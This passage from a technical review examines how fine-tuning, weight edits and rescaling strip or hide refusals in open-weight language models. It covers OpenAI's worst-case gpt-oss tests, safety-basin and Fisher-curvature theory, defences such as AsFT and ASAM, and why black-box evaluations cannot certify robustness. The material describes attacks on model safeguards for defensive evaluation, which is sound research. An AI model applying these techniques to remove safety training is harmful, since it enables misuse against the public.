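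Finally, someone who has the weights can compute a change to them and apply it directly, without training. Hossain and colleagues include this among the increasingly accessible ways to remove refusals. A budget counted in training steps doesn't account for such a change, so a long recovery time isn't evidence that a model resists it. Their suite also includes an attack that alters the model's internal signals while it runs. Claims about updates don't cover that attack, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

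### Unlimited retraining

Unlimited retraining can turn any model into an unsafe one, so no model is robust to a set that includes it.

An attacker can always discard the defended weights and get an equally capable unsafe model another way, such as by training one from scratch or stripping the safeguards from a less protected rival model. No defence can therefore raise the attacker's cost above $C$, the cost of the cheapest such alternative.

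Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests controlling these attackers' access to computing power instead. Excluding them is reasonable for the largest models, but less so for small models, which are much cheaper to train. Rosati and colleagues also exclude distillation, which is training a new model on the defended model's outputs.

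### Resistance and correction

Suppose a developer learns after release that its model recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. If the model resisted every update, nobody could correct this error by training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has this drawback, since it blocks training on harmless data as well as harmful data.

A simple case shows why the two are hard to separate. Imagine a model that either refuses, with probability $p$, or complies. It computes $p$ from a score $z$, a weighted sum of its inputs, by the usual formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is $-\log p$ when training teaches it to refuse and $-\log(1-p)$ when training teaches it to comply. The slopes of these losses have opposite signs, but their curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is the same:

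$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\big(-\log p\big) = \frac{d^2}{dz^2}\big(-\log(1-p)\big) = p(1-p).$$

The defence raises curvature, which forces anyone training the model to take tiny steps. In this case, it would hinder a developer restoring refusals as much as an attacker removing them.

A defence could resist some updates and allow others by making resistance depend on the training data, which Rosati and colleagues suggest as future work. Resistance could also depend on who is training the model, for example through cryptographic methods that block unauthorized changes to the weights. Alternatively, a developer can correct a private, undefended copy, reapply the defence and publish the result, but cannot make anyone replace the old version.

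A specification needs one set of updates that must not produce the forbidden behaviour and another that must still work, including corrections and harmless customer training (the trainability condition). The two sets can overlap. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that training for ordinary scientific or cybersecurity skills can also increase dangerous abilities. For such data, the developer has to choose between blocking some legitimate users and accepting some risk, because the model learns the same things whatever the user intends.

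### When an update ruins the model

Researchers disagree about how to score a defence when the attack leaves the model useless. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success. They treat a model as ruined when its perplexity doubles, meaning the probability it gives to the correct next token has typically halved. Their defence succeeds almost entirely in this way. In their main comparison with other methods, the defended model collapsed after about ten training steps at every step size they tried.

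A good argument for this convention is that an attacker gains little from a model that produces nonsense. Hossain and colleagues likewise count an attack as successful only if the model loses no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that without this limit, some models looked harmful because they no longer refused, although they might have been too damaged to give practical help.

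However, a damaged model can still be dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the cap from 10% to 20%, the worst harmfulness scores rose, sharply for two of the smaller models. They accept that some attacks may succeed without preserving the model's ability. Writing a convincing phishing email, for example, takes less ability than solving problems in a laboratory.

Whether a model collapses can also depend on chance. Rosati and colleagues ran each attack three times, and at intermediate strengths of their defence some runs of harmful fine-tuning collapsed while others did not. An attacker can keep a run that worked. Collapse should therefore count in the defence's favour only if no update in $U$ leaves the model both harmful and useful. Collapse caused by an ordinary customer's fine-tuning should always count as a failure.

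### OpenAI's choice for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because a determined attacker would modify the model first.

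"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could do substantial further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate such an attacker, OpenAI's researchers mainly used reinforcement learning with the company's own training system. They concentrated on biology and cybersecurity, and left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level in that area and further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

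Wallace and colleagues trained the model so that its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. The case for release therefore rested instead on the claim that, even after this training, the model would not reach the level of ability that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

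In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". The fine-tuned model also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tests, so removing refusals could not help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area.

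Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models that attackers could already download, and concluded that releasing it would add little to the existing risk. They did not apply the same hostile training to those models, so the comparison probably overstates the risk gpt-oss added. But they warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

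The study shows what one capable team achieved, not the worst that any attacker in the set could do. The specialist datasets were fairly small and the surrounding software was simple. The team also did no further pre-training on biology, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under an agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" in biology and chemistry in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to them.

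METR also describes a case outside the study's scope, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. Excluding this case leaves a serious gap for open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. Other users can then simply download the modified model, so a claim about attackers should assume the budget of the best-equipped person who is likely to share the result.

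### Other open-weight releases

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training because its weights would be open, and that it met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement does not specify a set of updates or describe a worst-case fine-tuning test. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results, and Meta promises a full evaluation report.

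Outside researchers sometimes run such tests. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, had excluded dangerous pathogens from its training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a collaboration that found harmful knowledge could persist in the model and that common techniques, including fine-tuning, could recover it. Filtering had seemed to be a safeguard that fine-tuning could not easily remove, and tests without fine-tuning would have missed the problem.

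### An example specification

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model with 8 billion weights and expects hospitals, schools and software companies to adapt it. The developer makes one claim about ordinary updates and another about hostile ones.

| | Ordinary updates | Hostile updates |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden behaviour | Usable help with weapons, computer attacks or fraud | Near-expert skill at solving laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons |
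| Updates covered | Supervised fine-tuning, full or low-rank, on jobs sampled from a list of customer tasks, followed in half the cases by rounding to 8 or 4 bits | Any combination of fine-tuning, further pre-training, compression, pruning, direct edits and merging, with other models contributing at most half the weight in total |
| Budget | 10,000 examples, three passes, step sizes from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $50,000 of computing and one month's work by two skilled engineers |
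| Utility floor | General test scores fall by at most 5% | None |
| Training that must still work | Customer tasks improve at least 90% as much as on an undefended copy, and 500 corrective examples remove a deliberately planted error | Not applicable |
| Threshold | At most 2% of sampled answers to a fixed set of 400 harmful requests are harmful, after at least 95% of updates | At least 10 percentage points below specialists on each of two named tests, after every update |

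The developer does not claim that refusals will survive an attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of tampering defences, which found that the developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but the best defence withstood only several hundred when outsiders tested it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If each step uses 16 examples of 500 tokens, 300 steps on this model take about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in five minutes.

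The hostile budget is much smaller than OpenAI's because the model is smaller. Training the model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 hours on the same chip, or $1.25 million at $2.50 an hour, so a seven-figure budget could pay for a new model. The $50,000 budget buys 20,000 hours, about 4% of the time needed to train from scratch.

The hostile claim needs no utility floor because its threshold is itself a test of ability, and a ruined model would fail it.

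To support the ordinary claim, the developer could sample 60 updates and check that every one meets the threshold and the utility floor. Training at the full budget takes about half an hour per update on one chip, so all 60 take only about 30 chip-hours. If one update fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from just under 5% to about 7.7%, and the developer must sample more updates or weaken the claim. A single hostile run that crosses the threshold refutes the claim about every update within the budget. If every hostile run stays below the threshold, the developer can report who tried, what they tried and how much they spent, but that claim remains unproved.

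## Whether a small update is a safe one

A claim that covers every update within some distance of the original weights is easy to apply, because anyone with both sets of weights can compute that distance. But how far a model's weights can safely move depends heavily on the direction. Models withstand large random changes to their weights, while much smaller changes from training can remove their refusals.

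### Safety basins

The case for distance rests on experiments with random changes. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the weights of aligned models and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. They found what they called a safety basin. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues recount in *AsFT* (2026), safety held steady near the original weights and fell sharply further out. If $S$ is the attack success rate and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are random directions of length 1, the basin contains the moves $(\alpha, \beta)$ for which

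$$S(\theta + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2) \le S_{\text{threshold}}.$$

Peng and colleagues also proposed a score, VISAGE, which averages the safety margin over randomly changed copies of a model. A wider or deeper basin gets a higher score.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to other abilities. They moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals. Scores barely changed within a certain distance, called the basin, and collapsed beyond it. In the Llama and Qwen models, refusals held up as far out as general knowledge did, but in the Mistral model they failed at a much shorter distance. Larger models had wider basins.

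A few random directions might not represent the rest, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. They found, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions cause no measured loss of refusals at that noise level.

The floor of the basin is flat partly because each answer was scored as either safe or unsafe. When Chen and colleagues used probabilities instead, the landscape was smooth. A model could therefore become less likely to refuse while its safe-or-unsafe score stayed the same. If the model samples its responses, the risk of a rare harmful answer could rise even well inside the basin.

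### Typical and worst directions

Chen and colleagues then used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction, keeping the total length of the change equal to that of the random changes. Every model lost all the tested abilities at the smallest distance they plotted along this direction.

Fine-tuning directions fall between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official fine-tuned version of the same model behaved much like a random one. One pass over Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, produced a direction with a narrower and steeper basin. Ten training steps on harmful examples produced a direction along which refusals collapsed quickly, while the model kept its abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

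Chen and colleagues conjecture that benign fine-tuning preserves abilities as long as it stays inside the basin. They use "benign" only for training on data similar to the model's original training data, so the conjecture doesn't cover their own Alpaca run. A hospital's records might differ from the original data even more than the Alpaca data does.

They also show that the size of the basin limits the damage from any update, including the worst one, but only for a smoothed version of the model. Smoothing replaces the model's score with the average score of many copies with random noise in their weights. Suppose the noise on each weight has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the average score is $p$. By a standard result for Gaussian noise, an update $\Delta\theta$ leaves the average score at no less than

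$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is the Euclidean length of the update.

With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the average score is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.91 after an update of length 0.01, but only at or above 0.63 after one of length 0.02. The noise moves a model with 7 billion weights a distance of about 840, so a basin hundreds of units wide in random directions guarantees safety for only about a hundredth of a unit in the worst direction. A single training step can be longer than that. Adam, a widely used optimizer, moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate on its first step, which at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ moves the same model a distance of about 1.7.

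### Why random directions mislead

Suppose a model has $n$ weights and its refusals depend on only $d$ independent directions in the space of those weights. Springer and colleagues prove that about $d/n$ of a random update's squared length lies in these directions. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $n$ = 7 billion, that fraction is about 1.4 parts in 10 million.

If all the sensitive directions matter equally and the others don't matter at all, an update that lies entirely within the sensitive directions does 7 million times as much damage as a random update of the same length. The random update would have to be about 2,600 times as long to do the same damage.

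Testing more random directions doesn't solve the problem. A dangerous direction may be so rare that a billion random draws would miss it, but training follows the gradient of a loss. If that gradient points into the sensitive directions, every run on similar data will move the model that way. Basin width, like VISAGE, is therefore much weaker evidence about fine-tuning than about accidental noise, such as rounding errors or faulty memory.

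### How training can drift into sensitive directions

There is no obvious reason for the gradient of harmless fine-tuning to point into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues argue that even if it avoids them at first, it may not continue to do so.

They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix,

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)^\top\big],$$

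where $x$ is a prompt that tests a safety skill, $y$ is a response and $\theta^*$ is the original weights. The matrix records how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of the model's responses. For a small update, the KL-based loss of alignment is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta.$$

The eigenvectors of $F$ are independent directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity along one of them. The sensitive subspace consists of the $d$ directions with the largest eigenvalues. Let $P$ be the operation that keeps only the part of an update inside this subspace. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights, and let $H$ be its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

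- Low-rank sensitivity: each of the $d$ leading directions has a sensitivity of at least $\lambda$, and the sensitivities of all the others add up to at most a small $\varepsilon$.
- Initial orthogonality: the gradient starts almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, so $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
- Curvature coupling: as training proceeds, the gradient turns into the subspace at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so $\|F^{1/2} P H g\| \ge \gamma$.

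A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero, shows how this works. It computes its probability of refusing, $p$, from a score in the same way as the earlier refuse-or-comply model. The score is $s_0 - y$, so $p$ depends only on $y$. Near the starting point, the fine-tuning loss is $-x - xy$ plus a constant. Its slope with respect to $y$ is $-x$, which is zero at the start, so training at first moves only $x$. Once $x$ has grown, this slope is negative and $y$ begins to rise.

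If the steps are very small, training time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. After time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$. The Fisher information for $y$ is $p(1-p)$, so the loss of alignment is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,y^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,p(1-p)\,t^4.$$

Doubling the training time makes this 16 times as large.

The general argument follows the same steps. Under continuous gradient descent, the weights move by

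$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3).$$

Initial orthogonality makes the first term nearly zero inside the sensitive subspace, but curvature coupling keeps the second term from vanishing. Springer and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity-weighted movement inside the subspace is at least $\gamma t^2/2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$. The loss of alignment depends on the square of this movement, so their lower bound on that loss grows as $t^4$.

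If the gradient points into the sensitive subspace from the start, damage grows as $t^2$, so it is larger early on than under the quartic law. The quartic law describes fine-tuning that looks harmless at first. If damage grew as $t^4$ for a whole run, a test one tenth of the way through would detect only a ten-thousandth of the final loss.

### Whether the damage is inevitable

The February 2026 version of *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calls this degradation "structurally inevitable". "Inevitable" is too strong, even for models that meet the three conditions.

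The theory assumes that the original model behaves ideally, though Springer and colleagues state that weaker assumptions would be enough. It also treats training as continuous gradient descent, whereas real training uses mini-batches and finite steps. The bound holds only for an initial period of unspecified length, and the term $-\varepsilon t$ makes it uninformative until $t$ exceeds about $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. It is unknown whether real models meet the curvature condition, because Springer and colleagues consider that checking it would take too much computation for large models.

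The step from $t^2$ to $t^4$ also assumes that other changes in the score don't offset the effect of the $t^2$ change, which the three conditions don't guarantee. For example, the score in the two-weight model could instead be $s_0 - y + x^2/2$. At the start, refusals still depend only on $y$, so the model meets the conditions with the same values. Training is unchanged, and $y$ still grows as $t^2/2$. But the rise in $x^2/2$ almost exactly offsets the rise in $y$, so the score changes by only about $t^4/8$ and the loss of alignment grows as $t^8$. At $t = 0.2$, the quartic formula overstates the loss about 10,000 times.

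This happens because the sensitive direction turns as $x$ changes. Springer and colleagues say this turning affects only constant factors and smaller terms, but in this example it cancels the main term. Such a neat cancellation would be unusual in a real model, so the quartic law may still be a good guide to many cases. But it can't be a theorem without a condition that rules out the exception.

A June 2026 abstract describes the same framework more cautiously. It is listed, apparently by mistake, under the title of Turbal, Metevier and colleagues' *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026). The abstract drops the word "inevitable" and says that curvature "can induce" drift into sensitive regions and that the conditions are "sufficient" for degradation. The new wording correctly makes the result conditional, but the two-weight example shows that the conditions in the February version are not sufficient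 for quartic growth.

Springer and colleagues' experiments support parts of the theory. They used 100 safe responses to estimate the Fisher matrix separately for each block of weights in a model, and found that a few directions accounted for much of the sensitivity. Guo, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in another model in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). The most sensitive direction in each block accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

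*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* disputes the further idea that safety has its own directions, which a developer could isolate and protect. Its claim need not conflict with low-rank sensitivity, since refusals could depend on a few directions that ordinary skills also use. But in that case harmless fine-tuning would likely change the weights along those directions from the start, and the damage would begin even without curvature.

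Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity predicts harm by fine-tuning two small models on seven datasets. For each update, they calculated an overlap score, which estimates $\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the harmfulness of the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on three ordinary datasets raised this to between 1.38 and 1.77, while bad medical advice raised it to 3.65 and openly harmful examples to 4.51. Overlap scores were generally higher for the datasets that caused more harm.

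The overlap score missed one important case, a set of 100 ordinary instructions chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. This set raised the harmfulness rating to 3.70, but its overlap score was similar to those of the harmless sets. The score also failed to track harm after low-rank fine-tuning. It grows with the square of an update's length, so some of its success may reflect larger updates. Because it requires the finished update, it can help screen a fine-tuned model but can't predict the damage before training.

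Low-rank fine-tuning on dialogue summaries or mathematics problems left the Llama model's rating at 1.10, slightly below where it started. These tests can't rule out small or rare failures, but they don't support the view that all fine-tuning causes noticeable harm. None of the experiments tested whether harm grows as the fourth power of training time.

### Small movements that change other behaviour

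Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, reach a related conclusion without assuming anything about safety. They study spillover, the change that fine-tuning causes on inputs outside the training task:

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|f_{\hat\theta}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\hat\theta$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning.

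The simplest case is a linear model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. To raise its output by 1 on the input $(1, 1)$, gradient descent raises both weights by 0.5, which also raises the output on $(1, 0)$ by 0.5. If the model first multiplies every feature by 1,000, raising both weights by 0.0005 makes the same correction. The weights move a thousandth as far, but the output on $(1, 0)$ still rises by 0.5.

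Awasthi and colleagues generalize this to nonlinear models. Gradient descent on a few examples moves the weights mainly along the directions that affect the outputs on those examples. If all these directions also affect the outputs on some other group of inputs, the other outputs must change too. Their lower bound on spillover is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{ov}}\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

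Here $\|r_0\|$ is the size of the error that fine-tuning has to correct, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the greatest sensitivity of the training outputs to the weights. The overlap $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to the training directions, taking the direction with the weakest response. The proof relies on the weights staying close to their starting point, because the model then behaves almost linearly and the spillover is easier to predict.

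The result applies to squared error, and the experiments used linear and simple nonlinear models. The bound becomes weaker as the number of examples grows, because a single training direction with no effect on the other inputs reduces it to zero. Spillover includes every change in output, even harmless or beneficial ones. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that staying close to the old weights preserves all other behaviour.

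A small update can also repair a model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 100 ordinary examples, which made them comply with many harmful requests. Further training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, restored safety by looking for an update that would make harmful answers less probable while limiting $\sqrt{\Delta\theta^\top H \Delta\theta}$, where $H$ is now the curvature of the loss on ordinary tasks. By this measure, a large change in the parameters counts as small if it hardly affects those tasks. After the repair, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3.0% of 382 test requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 1.5%.

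### A narrow basin along the alignment direction

To find a direction in which a model could move safely, Yang and colleagues subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version and called the difference the alignment direction. They then compared how far three models could safely move in this direction and in one obtained by training on harmful examples. Llama-2 could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction, Qwen-2 44 times and Gemma-2 67 times. Yang and colleagues call the region where a model stays safe a narrow safety basin.

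AsFT penalizes the part of an update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to classify news articles on a training set of 1,000 examples, 10% of which were harmful. The model gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests after ordinary low-rank fine-tuning and 4.0% after AsFT, with the same accuracy on the news task. Averaged over four models, AsFT reduced unsafe answers from 43.1% to 7.6% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. When the training data contained no harmful examples, AsFT reduced Llama-2's unsafe answers only slightly, from 2.4% to 1.6%.

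These gains don't show that perpendicular movement is dangerous in general. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, including the random directions that models tolerate well. The penalty may work partly by making the whole update smaller. Yang and colleagues found that penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not reduce harm, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because that movement may be only a tiny part of the update. A better test would compare AsFT with a penalty on all movement, adjusted so that both produce updates of the same length.

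### Attempts to widen the basin

A model can be fragile even when the curvature around its starting weights is low, so flattening that region may not protect it. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, which cut the largest eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still raised the model's attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%.

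The flatness may partly reflect how confidently the model refused, especially as Guo and colleagues measured it on examples from the safety training set. In the simple refusal model, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time but only about 0.01 when it refuses 99% of the time. An update that lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 50% causes a KL divergence of 0.64. Estimating it from the starting curvature gives only 0.10, because the curvature increases as the refusal rate falls toward 50%.

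After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpest curvature for refusals in one part of the last layer had increased by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to this sharpening. The sharpening could also be a symptom of that loss, since their version of the Fisher matrix uses the gradients of fixed refusal answers, and these gradients tend to grow when the answers become less probable under the model.

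Guo and colleagues also tested adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), a training method that favours flat regions. At each step it moves the weights slightly in a direction that raises the training loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning on Alpaca for models that had received the extra safety training. Their rates were 0% before fine-tuning.

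| Model and number of examples | Ordinary full fine-tuning | ASAM | Low-rank fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

ASAM helped in all four cases, but low-rank fine-tuning helped much more. Both work only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use them. ASAM also flattens the loss on the customer's task, which may not make refusals more stable.

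The full fine-tuning runs were unusually destructive. With 5,000 examples, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Low-rank fine-tuning left the score at 63%. It may therefore have been safer largely because the training was gentler, and a model fully fine-tuned with better settings might keep more of its refusals.

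A developer can also try to widen the basin before release. *Aligned but Fragile* proposes a short additional stage after safety training. At each step, the developer adds random noise to the weights, then subtracts the same noise instead, and compares the two losses. The difference shows which way to move the weights to lower the average loss among their neighbours. The aim is to reduce the robustness gap,

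$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[f(\theta + \rho v)\big] - f(\theta),$$

where $f$ is the loss on safety examples, $v$ is random noise and $\rho$ sets its size. *Aligned but Fragile* proves that one sufficiently small step of this kind reduces the expected gap if ordinary safety training has fully converged, and reports that a few steps improved robustness in practice.

The theorem concerns random noise, so it doesn't establish resistance to fine-tuning. For small noise, the gap is about $\rho^2/2$ times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Reducing the sum can flatten the sharpest direction, but it can also flatten thousands of unimportant ones and leave the sharpest unchanged. There is some more direct evidence from Chen and colleagues, who found that training a model to withstand random noise helped it keep earlier abilities during later fine-tuning.

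Training a model to withstand disturbances can make it less safe if the disturbances are badly chosen. Vaccine, an existing defence, disturbs a model's internal representations of text during training to make its safety more robust. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that when the training data contains no harmful examples, these disturbances push the representations towards harmful behaviour. In one medical experiment, the attack success rate with Vaccine reached 99%.

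## What tests made before an update can and cannot show

Most safety tests are black-box evaluations, which check a model's answers to prompts but not its weights. The effect of an update depends on those weights. Bakman and colleagues prove that two models can give the same output for every input and still behave very differently after one gradient step. A black-box evaluation of the original model, however many prompts it uses, therefore can't guarantee alignment after an update.

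### Three networks with identical outputs

In the earlier two-weight network $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, the output depends only on the product of the weights. The pairs $(w_1, w_2)$ = (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) all have the product 1, so all three networks return their input unchanged.

Now train each network for one step of size 0.1 on the same example as before, the input 1 with the correct output 0.9. Each network starts with an error of 0.1, and the slope for each weight is again the error times the other weight, so the step changes the weights to

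$$w_1^+ = w_1 - 0.01\,w_2, \qquad w_2^+ = w_2 - 0.01\,w_1.$$

| Weights before | Weights after | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.99, 0.99) | 1 | 0.98 |
| (10, 0.1) | (9.999, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (100, 0.01) | (99.9999, −0.99) | 1 | −99 |

In the last network, the large weight causes a large correction to the small one, which falls from 0.01 to −0.99. The large weight then multiplies that change by 100.

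Moving from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) is a function-preserving rescaling. It leaves every output the same but alters how the network responds to training. For weights $(c, 1/c)$, the multiplier after this training step is

$$1.0001 - 0.01\left(c^2 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

### Why more prompts do not help

Suppose the only forbidden pair is the input 1 with the output −0.5. As before, the network with weights (1, 1) never produces it, whatever the step size. A network with weights of about 12.25 and 0.0816 also returns its input unchanged, but the step of size 0.1 changes its output for the input 1 to −0.5. So the first network is $V$-robust $O$-aligned, meaning that no single step on the training data makes it produce a forbidden pair, but the second is not.

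An evaluator who can only query the networks gets the same answers from both, so any verdict based on those answers must be the same for both and wrong about one. Seeing the probabilities behind a language model's answers wouldn't help, because two models that compute exactly the same function also produce the same probabilities.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines a different problem, in which models behave safely during tests and unsafely in other contexts. The right prompt could expose such a model, but no prompt can distinguish the two networks above before the update.

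A test made before an update can refute a claim of $V$-robustness with one forbidden answer, because the definition includes a step of size zero, which leaves the model unchanged. The scores also provide a baseline for judging the updated model.

### Aiming the change at one input

With this training step, no rescaling can raise the two-weight network's multiplier above 0.98, and the output for every input changes by the same factor. A network with two hidden units, which sit between input and output, can fail more selectively.

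Consider a network that receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns $x_1$. In an ordinary version, the hidden units compute $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the output uses only the first. In a twin, they compute

$$h_1 = x_1 - 100x_2, \qquad h_2 = 100x_2,$$

and the output is $h_1 + h_2$. The terms in $x_2$ cancel, so the twin also returns $x_1$.

Train both for one step of size 0.1 on the input (1, 0) with the correct output 0.9. The ordinary network now returns $0.9801x_1$. In the twin, the step lowers the output weight on $h_1$ from 1 to 0.99 but leaves the weight on $h_2$ at 1. The terms in $x_2$ no longer cancel, and the twin returns

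$$0.9701x_1 + x_2.$$

On the training input, the two networks still nearly agree: the ordinary network gives 0.98 and the twin gives 0.97. On the input (1, 1), which was not used in training, the ordinary network gives 0.98 and the twin gives 1.97. If $k$ replaces 100 in the hidden units, the twin returns $0.9701x_1 + 0.01k\,x_2$ after the step. For any input where $x_2$ is not zero, some value of $k$ therefore produces any chosen output.

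### The general argument

Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to the last two layers of a larger network, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. Here $x$ is the list of numbers that the earlier layers pass on. They insert an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse between the two layers:

$$W_2' = W_2A, \qquad W_1' = A^{-1}W_1, \qquad W_2'W_1' = W_2W_1.$$

The matrices cancel, so every output stays the same. But they don't cancel in the gradients. Let $e_i$ be the error on training example $x_i$, and let $\bar{x} = \sum_i e_i x_i$ be the sum of the examples weighted by their errors. After one step of size $\alpha$, the output on a prompt $x_0$ is

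$$f^+(x_0) = f(x_0) - \alpha(\bar{x}^\top x_0)\,W_2SW_2^\top - \alpha\,(W_1\bar{x})^\top S^{-1}(W_1x_0) + \alpha^2(W_2W_1\bar{x})(\bar{x}^\top x_0),$$

where $S = AA^\top$. The original output $f(x_0)$ doesn't depend on $A$, but the two middle terms do.

The builder of the twin can make $S$ very small along some direction $v$ in the hidden layer. Its inverse is then very large along $v$, and the term containing $S^{-1}$ dominates. The sign of $(v^\top W_1\bar{x})(v^\top W_1x_0)$ determines whether that term raises or lowers the output. If $W_1\bar{x}$ and $W_1x_0$ aren't parallel, this product is positive for some directions $v$ and negative for others, so the builder can push the output as far up or down as needed. Because the output changes continuously with $S$, some choice of $S$ produces the chosen forbidden value.

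The proof needs a width of at least two because, with one hidden unit, both vectors are single numbers and there is no choice of direction.

### How much a network can hide

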